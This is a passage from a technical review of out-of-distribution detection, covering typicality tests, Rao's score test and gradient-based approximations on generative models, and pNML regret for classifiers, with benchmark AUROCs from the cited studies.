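Later work mostly supports misestimation and explains more specifically where the error comes from. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images. Images of house numbers are smooth, so such a model predicts their pixels easily.

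Choi and colleagues had already found direct evidence of a poor fit. An accurate flow would map CIFAR-10 images to vectors with lengths near 55.4, varying by only about 0.7. Their Glow models mapped images of CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces to vectors with average lengths between 42 and 54. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) used a known true distribution and found that only about 40% of the samples from each learned model fell in the true typical set, compared with about 95% for a correct model.

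Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) provide the most extensive evidence in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of network. The ranking from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++ (1 would mean an identical order). The rankings also correlated with how well each image compresses as a JPEG file, at 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for the diffusion model. DINOv2, a network that learns image features without labels, was an exception, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

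These correlations alone don't prove the models wrong, since simple images may have a higher density under the true distribution too. Lu and colleagues found stronger evidence by training Glow on a single complex image. Its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the fully trained model. For iGPT, which predicts pixels in sequence, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.96. Most of the ranking therefore comes from the networks and how they are trained, rather than from what the training images have in common.

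Typicality still correctly describes how a model can assign high density to images it almost never generates. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that unnatural and blurry images occupy the highest-density regions of diffusion models. The typicality test is also still useful. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains in detection when applying the test to single images with a new diffusion model. But typicality doesn't explain why a model trained on one complicated image assigns higher density to simple ones.

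*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes a fix that works largely without relying on the density. The method compares each input with stored familiar examples and perturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs. It still works when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, and in that case the information about what is unfamiliar must come from the comparison.

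*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most repairs for reducing a model's response to one or a few numbers based on the overall likelihood. It compares batches using the likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a density model built from simpler distributions. Other methods keep the overall likelihood and combine a typicality test with one based on the log-likelihood gradient.

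## Rao's score test on generative models

The score test, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1948, checks whether a model's fitted parameters still suit new data. It uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to those parameters. Two images with the same likelihood can have gradients that point in quite different directions, so the gradient contains information that the likelihood lacks. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues applied the test to deep density models in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*. They also measured the plain length of the gradient on the same networks, which makes their paper the most direct comparison of a classical test with a heuristic score.

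### The hypothesis and the statistic

Suppose training on familiar data gave the parameters $\theta_0$. The null hypothesis is that the new inputs $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_n$ come from the model $f(x;\theta_0)$. The alternative is that they come from the same class with different parameters. If $L(\theta)$ is the total log-likelihood of the new inputs and $\mathcal{I}_n$ is their Fisher information ($n$ times that of one input), the score statistic is

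$$S=\nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}\,\mathcal{I}_n(\theta_0)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta_0).$$

For a model with $k$ parameters, $S$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom when the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, so its mean is $k$. If the inputs come from nearby parameters $\theta_1$ instead, the distribution becomes a non-central chi-squared (*Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions*, 2026), and the mean rises by $(\theta_1-\theta_0)^{\top}\mathcal{I}_n(\theta_1-\theta_0)$. The test is therefore most powerful against parameter changes that strongly affect the data.

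The classical likelihood-ratio and Wald tests address the same hypothesis. Their statistics are $2[L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta_0)]$ and $(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}\mathcal{I}_n(\hat\theta)(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ respectively, where $\hat\theta$ is the best fit to the new inputs. The score statistic needs only $\theta_0$, but to judge one image with either of these tests, we would have to fit a whole network to that image. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate $\hat\theta$ with a few optimisation steps from $\theta_0$, but the updates were too unstable to use.

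The Mahalanobis distance is also a score statistic. For a Gaussian with known covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the mean is $\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ and the Fisher information is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so $S=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$. Bergamin and colleagues derive this result approximately for a classifier's features, assuming well-separated classes of equal size.

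Both hypotheses assume that some member of the model class generated the new data. If the class is misspecified, $S$ can be large even for familiar inputs. In the earlier example, where the model is a Gaussian with variance fixed at 1 and the data have variance 4, $S$ for one input is its squared distance from the mean. It averages 4 instead of 1, and the 5% threshold of 3.84 flags 33% of familiar inputs. A large $S$ can therefore result from an unfamiliar input or a poor model, and its value doesn't distinguish the two.

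### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

Bergamin and colleagues combine the score test with the typicality test because each misses inputs that the other detects. They show this with a standard Gaussian whose mean is the only parameter. The model is correct, so misspecification causes none of the failures. For a single input, the gradient is $x$ and the Fisher information is the identity matrix, so $S=\|x\|^2$. In 1,000 dimensions, familiar inputs have an average $S$ of 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45.

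An input at the origin has $S=0$, the lowest possible value, so a test that flags large values of $S$ misses it. The typicality test easily detects it because the input's log-likelihood is 500 above the average for familiar inputs, whose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only 22.

Now take two inputs from the same Gaussian restricted to positive coordinates. Restricting the signs doesn't change the sizes of the coordinates, so the likelihoods have the same distribution as before and the typicality test is blind. But the two gradients now point in similar directions. A positive coordinate has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so the expected squared length of the summed gradient is

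$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2\|^2=1000\left(2+2\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\approx3{,}273,$$

compared with 2,000 for familiar inputs. The excess is about 14 standard deviations. (Dividing by $n=2$, as the definition of $S$ requires, gives 1,637 against 1,000.) One positive input alone has an expected $S$ of 1,000 and would escape the score test too.

A two-sided score test would easily fix the failure at the origin, because 0 is 22 standard deviations below the expected value. No test based on the likelihoods alone can help with the positive pair.

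### Combining p-values

Bergamin and colleagues turn each statistic into a p-value by ranking it among the values for held-out familiar images. They then combine the p-values $p_1,\dots,p_m$ with Fisher's method, which Ronald Fisher published in 1925:

$$X^2=-2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln p_j.$$

If the null hypothesis holds and the tests are independent, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. For two p-values with product $q$, the combined p-value is $q(1-\ln q)$. Two p-values of 0.06, neither significant at the 5% level, give 0.024. But p-values of 0.02 and 0.9 give 0.09, so combining the tests can lose a significant result when one of them is insensitive to the change.

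For a PixelCNN++ trained on pictures of clothing, the two statistics had a correlation of −0.014, and $X^2$ on familiar images closely followed the predicted distribution. But low correlation doesn't guarantee independence. In the Gaussian example with a single input, the two statistics are nearly uncorrelated but both depend only on $\|x\|^2$, so Fisher's method at a nominal 1% level would have a false alarm rate of about 2.6%. Ranking the combined value against those of held-out images, instead of relying on the chi-squared distribution, would correct this.

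When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level $\alpha$ if the p-values are valid and independent. It sorts the $N$ p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $i\alpha/N$, and flags the $i$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

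When clothing images were the familiar data and handwritten digits were the new data, the procedure flagged few familiar images and missed few digits at low values of $\alpha$. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only five images for any $\alpha$ below 0.2, all of them familiar.

Controlling false discoveries also takes a lot of held-out data. Flagging 10 unfamiliar images among 10,000 at $\alpha=0.05$ requires all 10 p-values to be at most 0.00005. A rank-based p-value that small requires about 20,000 held-out images, and Bergamin and colleagues had 3,000 for most data sets. Fisher's method can produce smaller p-values from the same images, but it assumes that the tests are independent far out in the tails.

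### What the test costs

The exact statistic is impractical to compute for deep networks because the Fisher information matrix is too large to store, and inverting it would take time proportional to $k^3$. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that the matrix for their Glow model, which has about 44 million parameters, would take up 7,700 terabytes. The matrix may not have an inverse anyway, since deep networks are singular models.

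Bergamin and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which they estimate from the $T$ training images:

$$d_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\partial\log f(x_t;\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2,\qquad \hat S=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{g_j^2}{d_j+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $g_j$ is the new input's gradient for parameter $j$, and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. Yann LeCun called a similar approximation of the Hessian "outrageously simplifying" in 1987.

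Estimating $d_j$ requires a separate gradient for every training image, because the average gradient is close to zero at the fitted parameters and squaring it would not work. Standard training code adds up the gradients of a batch, so the images were processed one at a time. Software such as BackPACK can return the separate gradients for a whole batch. The pass over the training set happens only once, and each new image then takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a weighted sum.

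The Fisher information is defined as an average over samples from the model, but Bergamin and colleagues averaged over training images because PixelCNN++ generates samples slowly, one pixel after another. As a result, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the average of $\hat S$ over the training images equals the number of parameters, however badly the model is specified. In the Gaussian with the wrong variance, using training data would divide the squared distance by 4 and bring the average back to 1. Ranking against held-out images also removes evidence that the model is misspecified. The practical version therefore detects inputs that are unusual compared with familiar ones, but it cannot show that the model is wrong for the familiar data.

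Replacing the whole matrix with the identity reduces computation further. The statistic becomes the squared length of the gradient, usually called the gradient norm, and requires no pass over the training data. It no longer has a known distribution under the null hypothesis, so it is a heuristic score.

### The score test against the gradient norm

Bergamin and colleagues tested two PixelCNN++ models, two Glow models and a hierarchical variational autoencoder on each of the three hardest pairs of data sets. The table gives AUROCs on single images for one PixelCNN++ and one Glow per pair. It also includes an easier pair that reverses the roles of CIFAR-10 and house numbers. CIFAR-100 contains photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but from 100 other classes.

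| Training data and new data | Model | Likelihood | Typicality | Gradient norm | Score statistic | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | PixelCNN++ | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Clothing, digits | Glow | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Glow | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
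| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The score statistic did well on all five models trained on clothing data, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.96. Fisher's method, which combined the score statistic with the typicality test, outperformed both on three of the models. On the other two, the typicality test performed at chance and lowered the combined performance.

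On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the gradient norm beat the score statistic on all five models, by as much as 0.80 to 0.64. Judged on this pair alone, the Fisher information seems to do more harm than good. But when the training data were house numbers, the gradient norm fell to 0.27 for PixelCNN++ and 0.10 for the autoencoder, which means that the unfamiliar images usually had the *smaller* gradients. The score statistic stayed at 0.95 or above. Someone who chose a detector by the usual benchmark would have picked the gradient norm and had no warning of this failure. (The plain likelihood works well on the reversed pair, so the score test isn't needed there.)

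Scaling gradients can reverse the ranking of which inputs look most unusual. Suppose a model has two parameters whose gradients are typically 100 and 1 on familiar inputs, and a new input has gradients of 50 and 10. Its gradient norm is about half the usual size. After dividing each gradient by its typical size, the squared length is about 100, compared with 2 for a familiar input. Without this scaling, a few parameters with large gradients can dominate the norm and hide an extreme value elsewhere.

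No method was useful on CIFAR-100, where the AUROCs stayed below 0.6 for single images and reached at most 0.63 for pairs of images. The score statistic also generally performed worse on natural images than on images of clothing. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation gets worse as models grow.

The results also depend on details unrelated to the test. Two checkpoints of one Glow model gave CIFAR-10 almost the same likelihood, but the score statistic detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.79 on one and 0.69 on the other. With photographs of faces as the out-of-distribution data, changing how they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels moved the AUROC for a Glow model from 0.66 to 0.93. A difference of a few points between detectors from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

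A mixture of 50 Gaussians, a much cruder model of CIFAR-10, gave an AUROC of 0.35 on house numbers. Bergamin and colleagues attribute this partly to the mixture's poor fit to natural images. If so, the score test can detect unfamiliar inputs only when the model is good, and a low value of $S$ is not evidence that it is.

### One scale for each layer

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, derived the same statistic differently. They asked how much a model's parameters would have to change if the new input were added to the training set, and approximated the answer to second order. This gives $g^{\top}\mathcal{F}^{-1}g$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the average outer product of the gradients on training data.

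The method computes a score separately for each layer and keeps some of the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's input $h$ and the backpropagated error signal $\delta$. The method approximates the layer's matrix by combining two smaller ones, the averages of $hh^{\top}$ and $\delta\delta^{\top}$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from $10^{12}$ to two million. The OOD score is the largest of the standardised layer scores.

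With an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC on faces at nine brightness levels ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 and was lowest near normal brightness. A rival method, which compares the likelihood with that of a second model trained on blurred images, had AUROCs ranging from 0.94 on very dark faces to 0.004 on very bright ones.

Dauncey and colleagues use a cruder approximation. They found that gradient sizes differ by orders of magnitude between layers but are similar within a layer, so they treat each layer's Fisher information as a multiple of the identity matrix. For each layer, they record the logarithm of the squared gradient length and fit a normal distribution to its values on held-out familiar images. An input's OOD score is its negative log-density under these distributions together. Unusually small gradients therefore raise the score too, which removes the one-sidedness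 that left the origin undetected.

They justify dropping the off-diagonal entries by noting that the diagonal ones are about five times as large on average. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a layer with 10,000 weights has 9,999 off-diagonal entries for every diagonal one, and their combined size can easily exceed it.

Their other argument for gradients is stronger. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density was that it depends on the coordinates of the data. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-density that doesn't contain the parameters, so it disappears from the gradient:

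$$\nabla_\theta\log p_Z(f(x);\theta)=\nabla_\theta\log p_X(x;\theta).$$

This problem affects densities in practice. Switching 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value coordinates changed their log-densities by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. The log-density gap between CIFAR-10 and house-number images that started the debate is only about one bit per dimension.

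Dauncey and colleagues tested all 20 pairings of five image data sets. With Glow and single images, their method had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the typicality test. With batches of five, the averages were 0.97 and 0.85. With diffusion models and single images, their method averaged only slightly higher than the typicality test (0.73 against 0.70), and on CIFAR-10 against house numbers it scored far lower (0.56 against 0.90). With an autoencoder that generated poor images, their method averaged only 0.54. Combining the layers with Fisher's method lowered the Glow average to 0.79, probably because neighbouring layers are strongly correlated.

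### Detection without a good fit

The chi-squared theory assumes that $\theta_0$ is the maximum likelihood estimate. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, deliberately broke this assumption by applying the layer-wise method to Glow models partway through training. For a model trained on house numbers, the AUROC on single CIFAR-10 images was 0.98 after 10 epochs and 0.92 after all 250. In most of their pairings, the early model did at least as well as the fully trained one. Exceptions included a model trained on CIFAR-10, whose AUROC on ImageNet images rose from 0.59 at epoch 100 to 0.70 at the end of training.

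This suggests that the hypothesis the method is supposed to test doesn't explain the method's success. Montazeran and Köthe think the method mainly picks up low-level features such as colours and textures, which a model learns early.

Their fully trained ImageNet model separated single CIFAR-10 images from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.9996, which is hard to believe as a measure of novelty. Dauncey and colleagues got 0.44 with the same method and kind of model, and they point out that no meaningful boundary separates the contents of the two data sets. The detector may have picked up a difference in how the images were resized, which the experiment with faces suggests it can do.

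### The locally most powerful Bayesian test

Kim, Shin and Kim (2021), in *Locally Most Powerful Bayesian Test for Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Generative Models*, compare two explanations of an input $x$: the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$, and the parameters that would result from adding $x$ to the $n$ training examples. They estimate the second without retraining as

$$\tilde\theta=\hat\theta+\frac1n H^{-1}g(x;\hat\theta),$$

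and the OOD score is $\log f(x;\tilde\theta)-\log f(x;\hat\theta)$. To first order this equals $g^{\top}H^{-1}g/n$, which is the score statistic with the Hessian in place of the Fisher information. It therefore has the same blind spot in the Gaussian example, where an input at the origin again gets a value of 0.

The name refers to a proof that, among alternatives close to $\hat\theta$, this choice maximises the probability that the likelihood ratio exceeds a given threshold. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests because it also holds for inputs from the training distribution, so the same choice maximises false alarms at that threshold. The proof doesn't establish the highest power for a given false alarm rate.

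The Hessian of a trained network has negative eigenvalues and many close to zero, so Kim and colleagues keep only the 20 largest for Glow and the 30 largest for an autoencoder. This can change the statistic substantially, because the inverse gives the most weight to the directions with the least curvature, which are the ones they discard. For example, with curvatures of 100 and 1 and gradients of 10 and 3, the full statistic is $1+9=10$, but keeping only the larger curvature leaves 1. Kim and colleagues argue that movements along flat directions barely change the network's output and mostly add noise. In their tests, adding more eigenvalues didn't steadily improve detection.

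For the autoencoder, they also hold the decoder fixed and compute the Hessian for the encoder alone. The encoder affects only the lower bound on the log-density, not the density itself, so here the alternative hypothesis isn't really a different distribution of images.

The score test worked well as a detector. With an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.93 for house numbers and 0.78 for faces, compared with 0.91 and 0.64 for a heuristic that corrects the likelihood for how well an image compresses as a PNG file. The test took 0.11 seconds per image, about nine times as long as the heuristic. It also required 56 minutes beforehand to find the eigenvectors for a network with 1.3 million parameters.

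### Later detectors

Gradients have since become somewhat less appealing. For classifiers, *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) found that gradient-based scores often did worse than simpler scores that need no backpropagation, and that predicted probabilities and internal features were enough for state-of-the-art detection.

Newer detectors for density models mostly differentiate with respect to the input instead of the parameters. *SCOPED* (2025) uses a relative of the information matrix equality. For data from a smooth density $p$,

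$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\log p(x)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\left[-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla_x^2\log p(x)\right].$$

The detector takes the ratio of the two quantities at a single input and treats an unusual ratio as a sign that the input is atypical. A diffusion model provides both quantities without labels or a matrix over the parameters. But the equality holds only on average, so one input with an unusual ratio doesn't show that the model is wrong.

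*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports much better results on the pairs where the score test did poorly. Its detector measures how accurately a diffusion model restores an image after adding noise, and how much the model's internal features change when the input changes slightly. It sets all its weights using only familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.986 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.876, taking 0.28 seconds per image. In the same comparison, the typicality test scores 0.714 and 0.558, and SCOPED 0.658 and 0.553. None of the 12 rival methods uses parameter gradients, so there is no direct comparison with the score test. But in the main experiments of Bergamin and colleagues, the best single-image results on these two pairs were 0.87 and 0.59.

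## Regret and weight sensitivity: could the same model class have answered differently?

When a network is underspecified, its prediction for a new picture can depend on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, call such a prediction underdetermined. This can be measured without a label for the picture, because it depends only on how much the prediction could change without worsening the fit to the training data.

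The most direct measure is the regret of predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML), a method that refits the model once for each possible label of the new input. Other measures avoid refitting by estimating how much the prediction would change if the weights changed in ways that the training data barely constrain.

### One refit for every label

For a new input $x$, pNML takes each label $y$ in turn, adds the pair $(x,y)$ to the training set and refits the model, which gives parameters $\hat\theta_y$. It then records the probability that the refitted model gives to that same label. These probabilities usually add up to more than 1, so pNML divides them by their sum to get its prediction, and the logarithm of the sum is the regret:

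$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\hat\theta_y}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\hat\theta_{y'}}(y'\mid x)},\qquad \Gamma(x)=\log\sum_{y'}p_{\hat\theta_{y'}}(y'\mid x).$$

Suppose that refitting the model with a picture labelled "cat" gives "cat" a probability of 95%, while refitting it with the same picture labelled "dog" gives "dog" a probability of 60%. These sum to 1.55, so the normalized probabilities are 0.61 and 0.39, and the regret is $\log 1.55 \approx 0.44$. If the training data had nearly ruled out "dog", the second refit might have given it only 6%, for a regret of 0.01. With $C$ classes, the regret ranges from 0, when refitting changes nothing, to $\log C$, when the model can fit any label with certainty.

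Regret compares a predictor with an imaginary learner called the genie, which is given the true label and uses the member of the model class that best fits the training set and the new example together. A predictor's regret is its log-loss minus the genie's. For pNML, the regret equals $\Gamma$ whatever the true label is. Any other prediction must give at least one label a lower probability than pNML does, and if that label is the true one, the regret is larger than $\Gamma$. So pNML has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

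Yaniv Fogel and Meir Feder proposed pNML for supervised learning in 2018, building on a result that Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987. The argument holds separately for every input and label, even if an adversary picked them, so it needs no assumption about how the data arose. This is attractive for OOD detection, where the distribution of the new inputs is unknown.

### Why a low regret doesn't mean the model is right

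The guarantee only compares pNML with the genie, which has to use the same model class. The log-loss of pNML is the regret plus the genie's log-loss. If every model in the class gives the true label of $x$ a low probability, the genie's loss will be large, but nobody can compute it without the label.

The straight line from earlier shows the difference. With $n$ training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding the point $(x,y)$ to a least-squares fit shrinks the line's error at $x$ by a factor of $1+s(x)$, where

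$$s(x)=\frac{1+12\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2}{n}.$$

If the noise is Gaussian with a known spread, the sum over labels becomes an integral equal to $1+s(x)$, so the regret is $\log(1+s(x))$.

| Training observations | Regret at $x=0.5$ | Regret at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |

The regret formula doesn't include the training labels, so the regret, like Bayesian uncertainty, shrinks with more data even when the model is wrong. If the true function is a parabola, the regret still shrinks while the fitted line stays off by more than 6 at $x=3$. The genie hardly does better, because one extra observation among 5,000 reduces that error by 1.5%.

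Regret measures underdetermination, which is a separate problem from misspecification. High regret means that labelled examples near $x$ could change the answer. When regret is low and the predictions are still wrong, more data of the same kind won't help, and the model class has to change. Enlarging the class can raise the regret, even if the larger class contains the truth, because a more flexible model can fit more of the possible labels.

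### Refitting a deep network

Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) carried out the refits in *Deep pNML* on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Separately for each of the ten labels, they added the test image with that label to the training set and trained for 10 more epochs (passes through the data), updating only the last block of layers and the final layer. Predicting one image therefore took 100 epochs, compared with 200 for the original training.

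Accuracy stayed at about 92%, but the average log-loss fell from 0.194 to 0.167. Its standard deviation fell from 0.822 to 0.314 because pNML made fewer confident mistakes. About 70% of the test images had a regret below 0.23, and pNML classified 99% of those correctly.

The regret also separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and random noise better than two scores based on the predicted probabilities. The comparison used only 100 images of each kind and measured divergences between histograms instead of AUROCs. For noise, the divergence was 3.58 with the regret and 0.79 with the maximum softmax probability.

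In another experiment, they altered test images slightly to mislead the network. At the strongest setting, the average log-loss of pNML rose from 0.18 to 1.72 (base-10 logarithms). The regret rose only from 0.15 to 0.33, and the remaining 1.39 was the genie's loss. An alarm based on the regret would therefore register only a small part of the increase in loss. Even after fine-tuning with the correct label, the network classified just 53% of these images correctly. But the fine-tuning was short and changed only the last layers, so other weights might have classified more of them correctly.

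Choosing how much of the network to refit is effectively choosing a model class, and it affects the results. When Bibas and colleagues refitted all the layers, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.244, worse than when they refitted only the last layers (0.173) and worse than the original network (0.203). Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, explain that a very expressive model can fit any label for a single input. The regret is then close to its maximum everywhere, including on inputs where extrapolation would be reasonable. They recommend restricting the class, for example by penalising large weights.

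Their main contribution is a faster way to refit. They summarise the training set as a Gaussian distribution over the weights, $q(\theta)$, which is centred on the trained weights and narrow in directions that the training data constrain. For each label, the method finds the weights that maximise

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log q(\theta).$$

This takes 5 or 10 optimisation steps on a single example and doesn't require the training data. The table gives the seconds per input with ten classes.

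| Network | Forward pass | Gaussian shortcut | Refitting for one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for digits | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 13.8 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0013 | 0.37 | 102 |
| WideResNet-28x10 | 0.004 | 1.1 | 359 |

The shortcut is hundreds of times faster than refitting but hundreds of times slower than an ordinary prediction. Its running time is proportional to the number of classes, so a VGG-16 with 1,000 classes would take over half a minute per image.

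Zhou and Levine tested calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On heavily blurred or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their method was better calibrated than averaging predictions over the same Gaussian. On ordinary handwritten digits, the method was too cautious because the Gaussian constrained the refits less than the real training set did. They did not measure how well the sum of the refitted probabilities detects OOD inputs.

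### A closed form for the last layer

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed the refits altogether by freezing every layer except the last. Let $\phi$ be the feature vector of the new input and $\Phi$ the matrix of training features, with one row per image. The formula depends on the leverage of the input:

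$$\kappa=\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad s=\phi^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi.$$

Here $s$ is the same quantity as for the straight line, computed from the network's features. It is small when the training features vary a lot in the direction of $\phi$ and large when they vary little. If part of $\phi$ lies outside the span of the training features, $\kappa$ is 1.

In a least-squares fit, $\kappa$ is the fraction of the gap between the current output and a new target that one added example closes. Applying this to the last layer raises the logit of the added label $i$ by $\kappa\log(1/p_i)$ and leaves the other logits unchanged, where $p_i$ is the network's original probability for that label. Converting back to probabilities and summing over labels gives

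$$\Gamma=\log\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_i^{\kappa}(1-p_i)}.$$

The table works this out for a network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Leverage $\kappa$ | Likelier label after its refit | Other label after its refit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.260 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.526 | 0.361 |

Nearly all the regret comes from the less likely label. At low leverage, adding the input with that label barely changes the network, but at full leverage it raises the label's probability from 10% to 53%.

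Setting $\kappa=1$ gives the upper limit. Each term becomes $p_i/(p_i+p_i(1-p_i))=1/(2-p_i)$, so the regret cannot exceed

$$\log\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{2-p_i}.$$

For two classes, this limit lies between 0.29 and 0.41, well below the $\log 2\approx0.69$ that a full refit could reach, because the closed-form formula moves each logit towards a finite target. A label that starts with almost no probability can therefore rise only to one half. Bibas and colleagues also derive the formula for squared error, whereas most classifiers train with cross-entropy. For both reasons, the formula is a rough substitute for refitting.

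The detector is very fast, though. It stores one matrix with a row per feature, which takes up about a megabyte for 512 features, and each input needs one forward pass and a small matrix product. The simple Mahalanobis distance needs about the same memory and computation. The leverage is closely related to that distance, but is measured from the origin instead of from the class averages. The detector also shares that distance's weakness of being unable to separate dogs from cats if their features coincide, because their regrets are then the same.

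Bibas and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, which would lower the images' regret. They therefore rescale every feature vector to length 1. Müller and Hein later made the same change to the Mahalanobis distance.

### The blind spot for confident predictions

When the leverage is small, the regret is approximately a product:

$$\Gamma\approx\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{C}p_i(1-p_i)\log\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

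The sum depends only on how undecided the network is. Regret has an advantage over the maximum softmax probability, because a familiar input with an ambiguous label has low leverage and therefore low regret. Bibas and colleagues show this with measurements of iris flowers from two overlapping species. Regret was low throughout the region where the species mix and rose only away from the data.

The disadvantage is that the product is also small for unfamiliar inputs when the network is confident. Suppose an unfamiliar input has a leverage of 0.5, but the network gives one of two classes a probability of 99.9999%. The regret is then 0.001, about a tenth of the 0.011 that the table gives for a familiar input with a 90% prediction. In a version of the flower example with well-separated species, the regret was low in two corners that contained no training data, because they were far from the decision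 boundary.

Bibas and colleagues present the low regret of confident predictions as a strength, reasoning that one more example would barely change such predictions. That is correct about regret, but classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and in those cases low regret is falsely reassuring.

They also state that a fully certain prediction has zero regret wherever the input lies, but their formula implies this only if $\kappa$ is below 1. At $\kappa=1$, a fully certain prediction between two classes has a regret of $\log 1.5\approx0.41$. This rarely matters in practice, because when there are many more training images than features, the training features normally span the whole space.

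Implementation details can also affect the blind spot. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.pnml*, from the open-source detector library pytorch-ood, computes the class probabilities from the rescaled features. Shortening the features usually makes the probabilities less extreme, so fewer inputs should get a regret near zero. However, the code has no separate rule for features outside the span of the training data, so it would give an input entirely outside the span a regret of zero, when the formula calls for the maximum leverage.

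### Results on 74 benchmarks

The closed form improved on earlier detectors in nearly all of the 74 combinations of training data, network and OOD data that Bibas and colleagues tested. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The WideResNet was trained with the energy method, which uses extra outlier images.

| New data | DenseNet: softmax, regret | ResNet-34: softmax, regret | WideResNet: energy, regret |
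|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (iSUN) | 0.70, 0.96 | 0.76, 0.83 | 0.78, 0.94 |
| Resized ImageNet | 0.72, 0.97 | 0.77, 0.84 | 0.71, 0.87 |
| House numbers | 0.83, 0.96 | 0.79, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.31, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.87 | 0.92, 1.00 |

The regret's largest gain over the maximum softmax probability was 69 points, on pure noise, where the softmax score did worse than chance. The regret gained at most 3.1 points over the two strongest earlier detectors, which already had AUROCs near 0.99 on most data sets. Its gain over the softmax score also depends heavily on the network. On scenes, the gain was 27 points for the DenseNet but only 7 for the ResNet.

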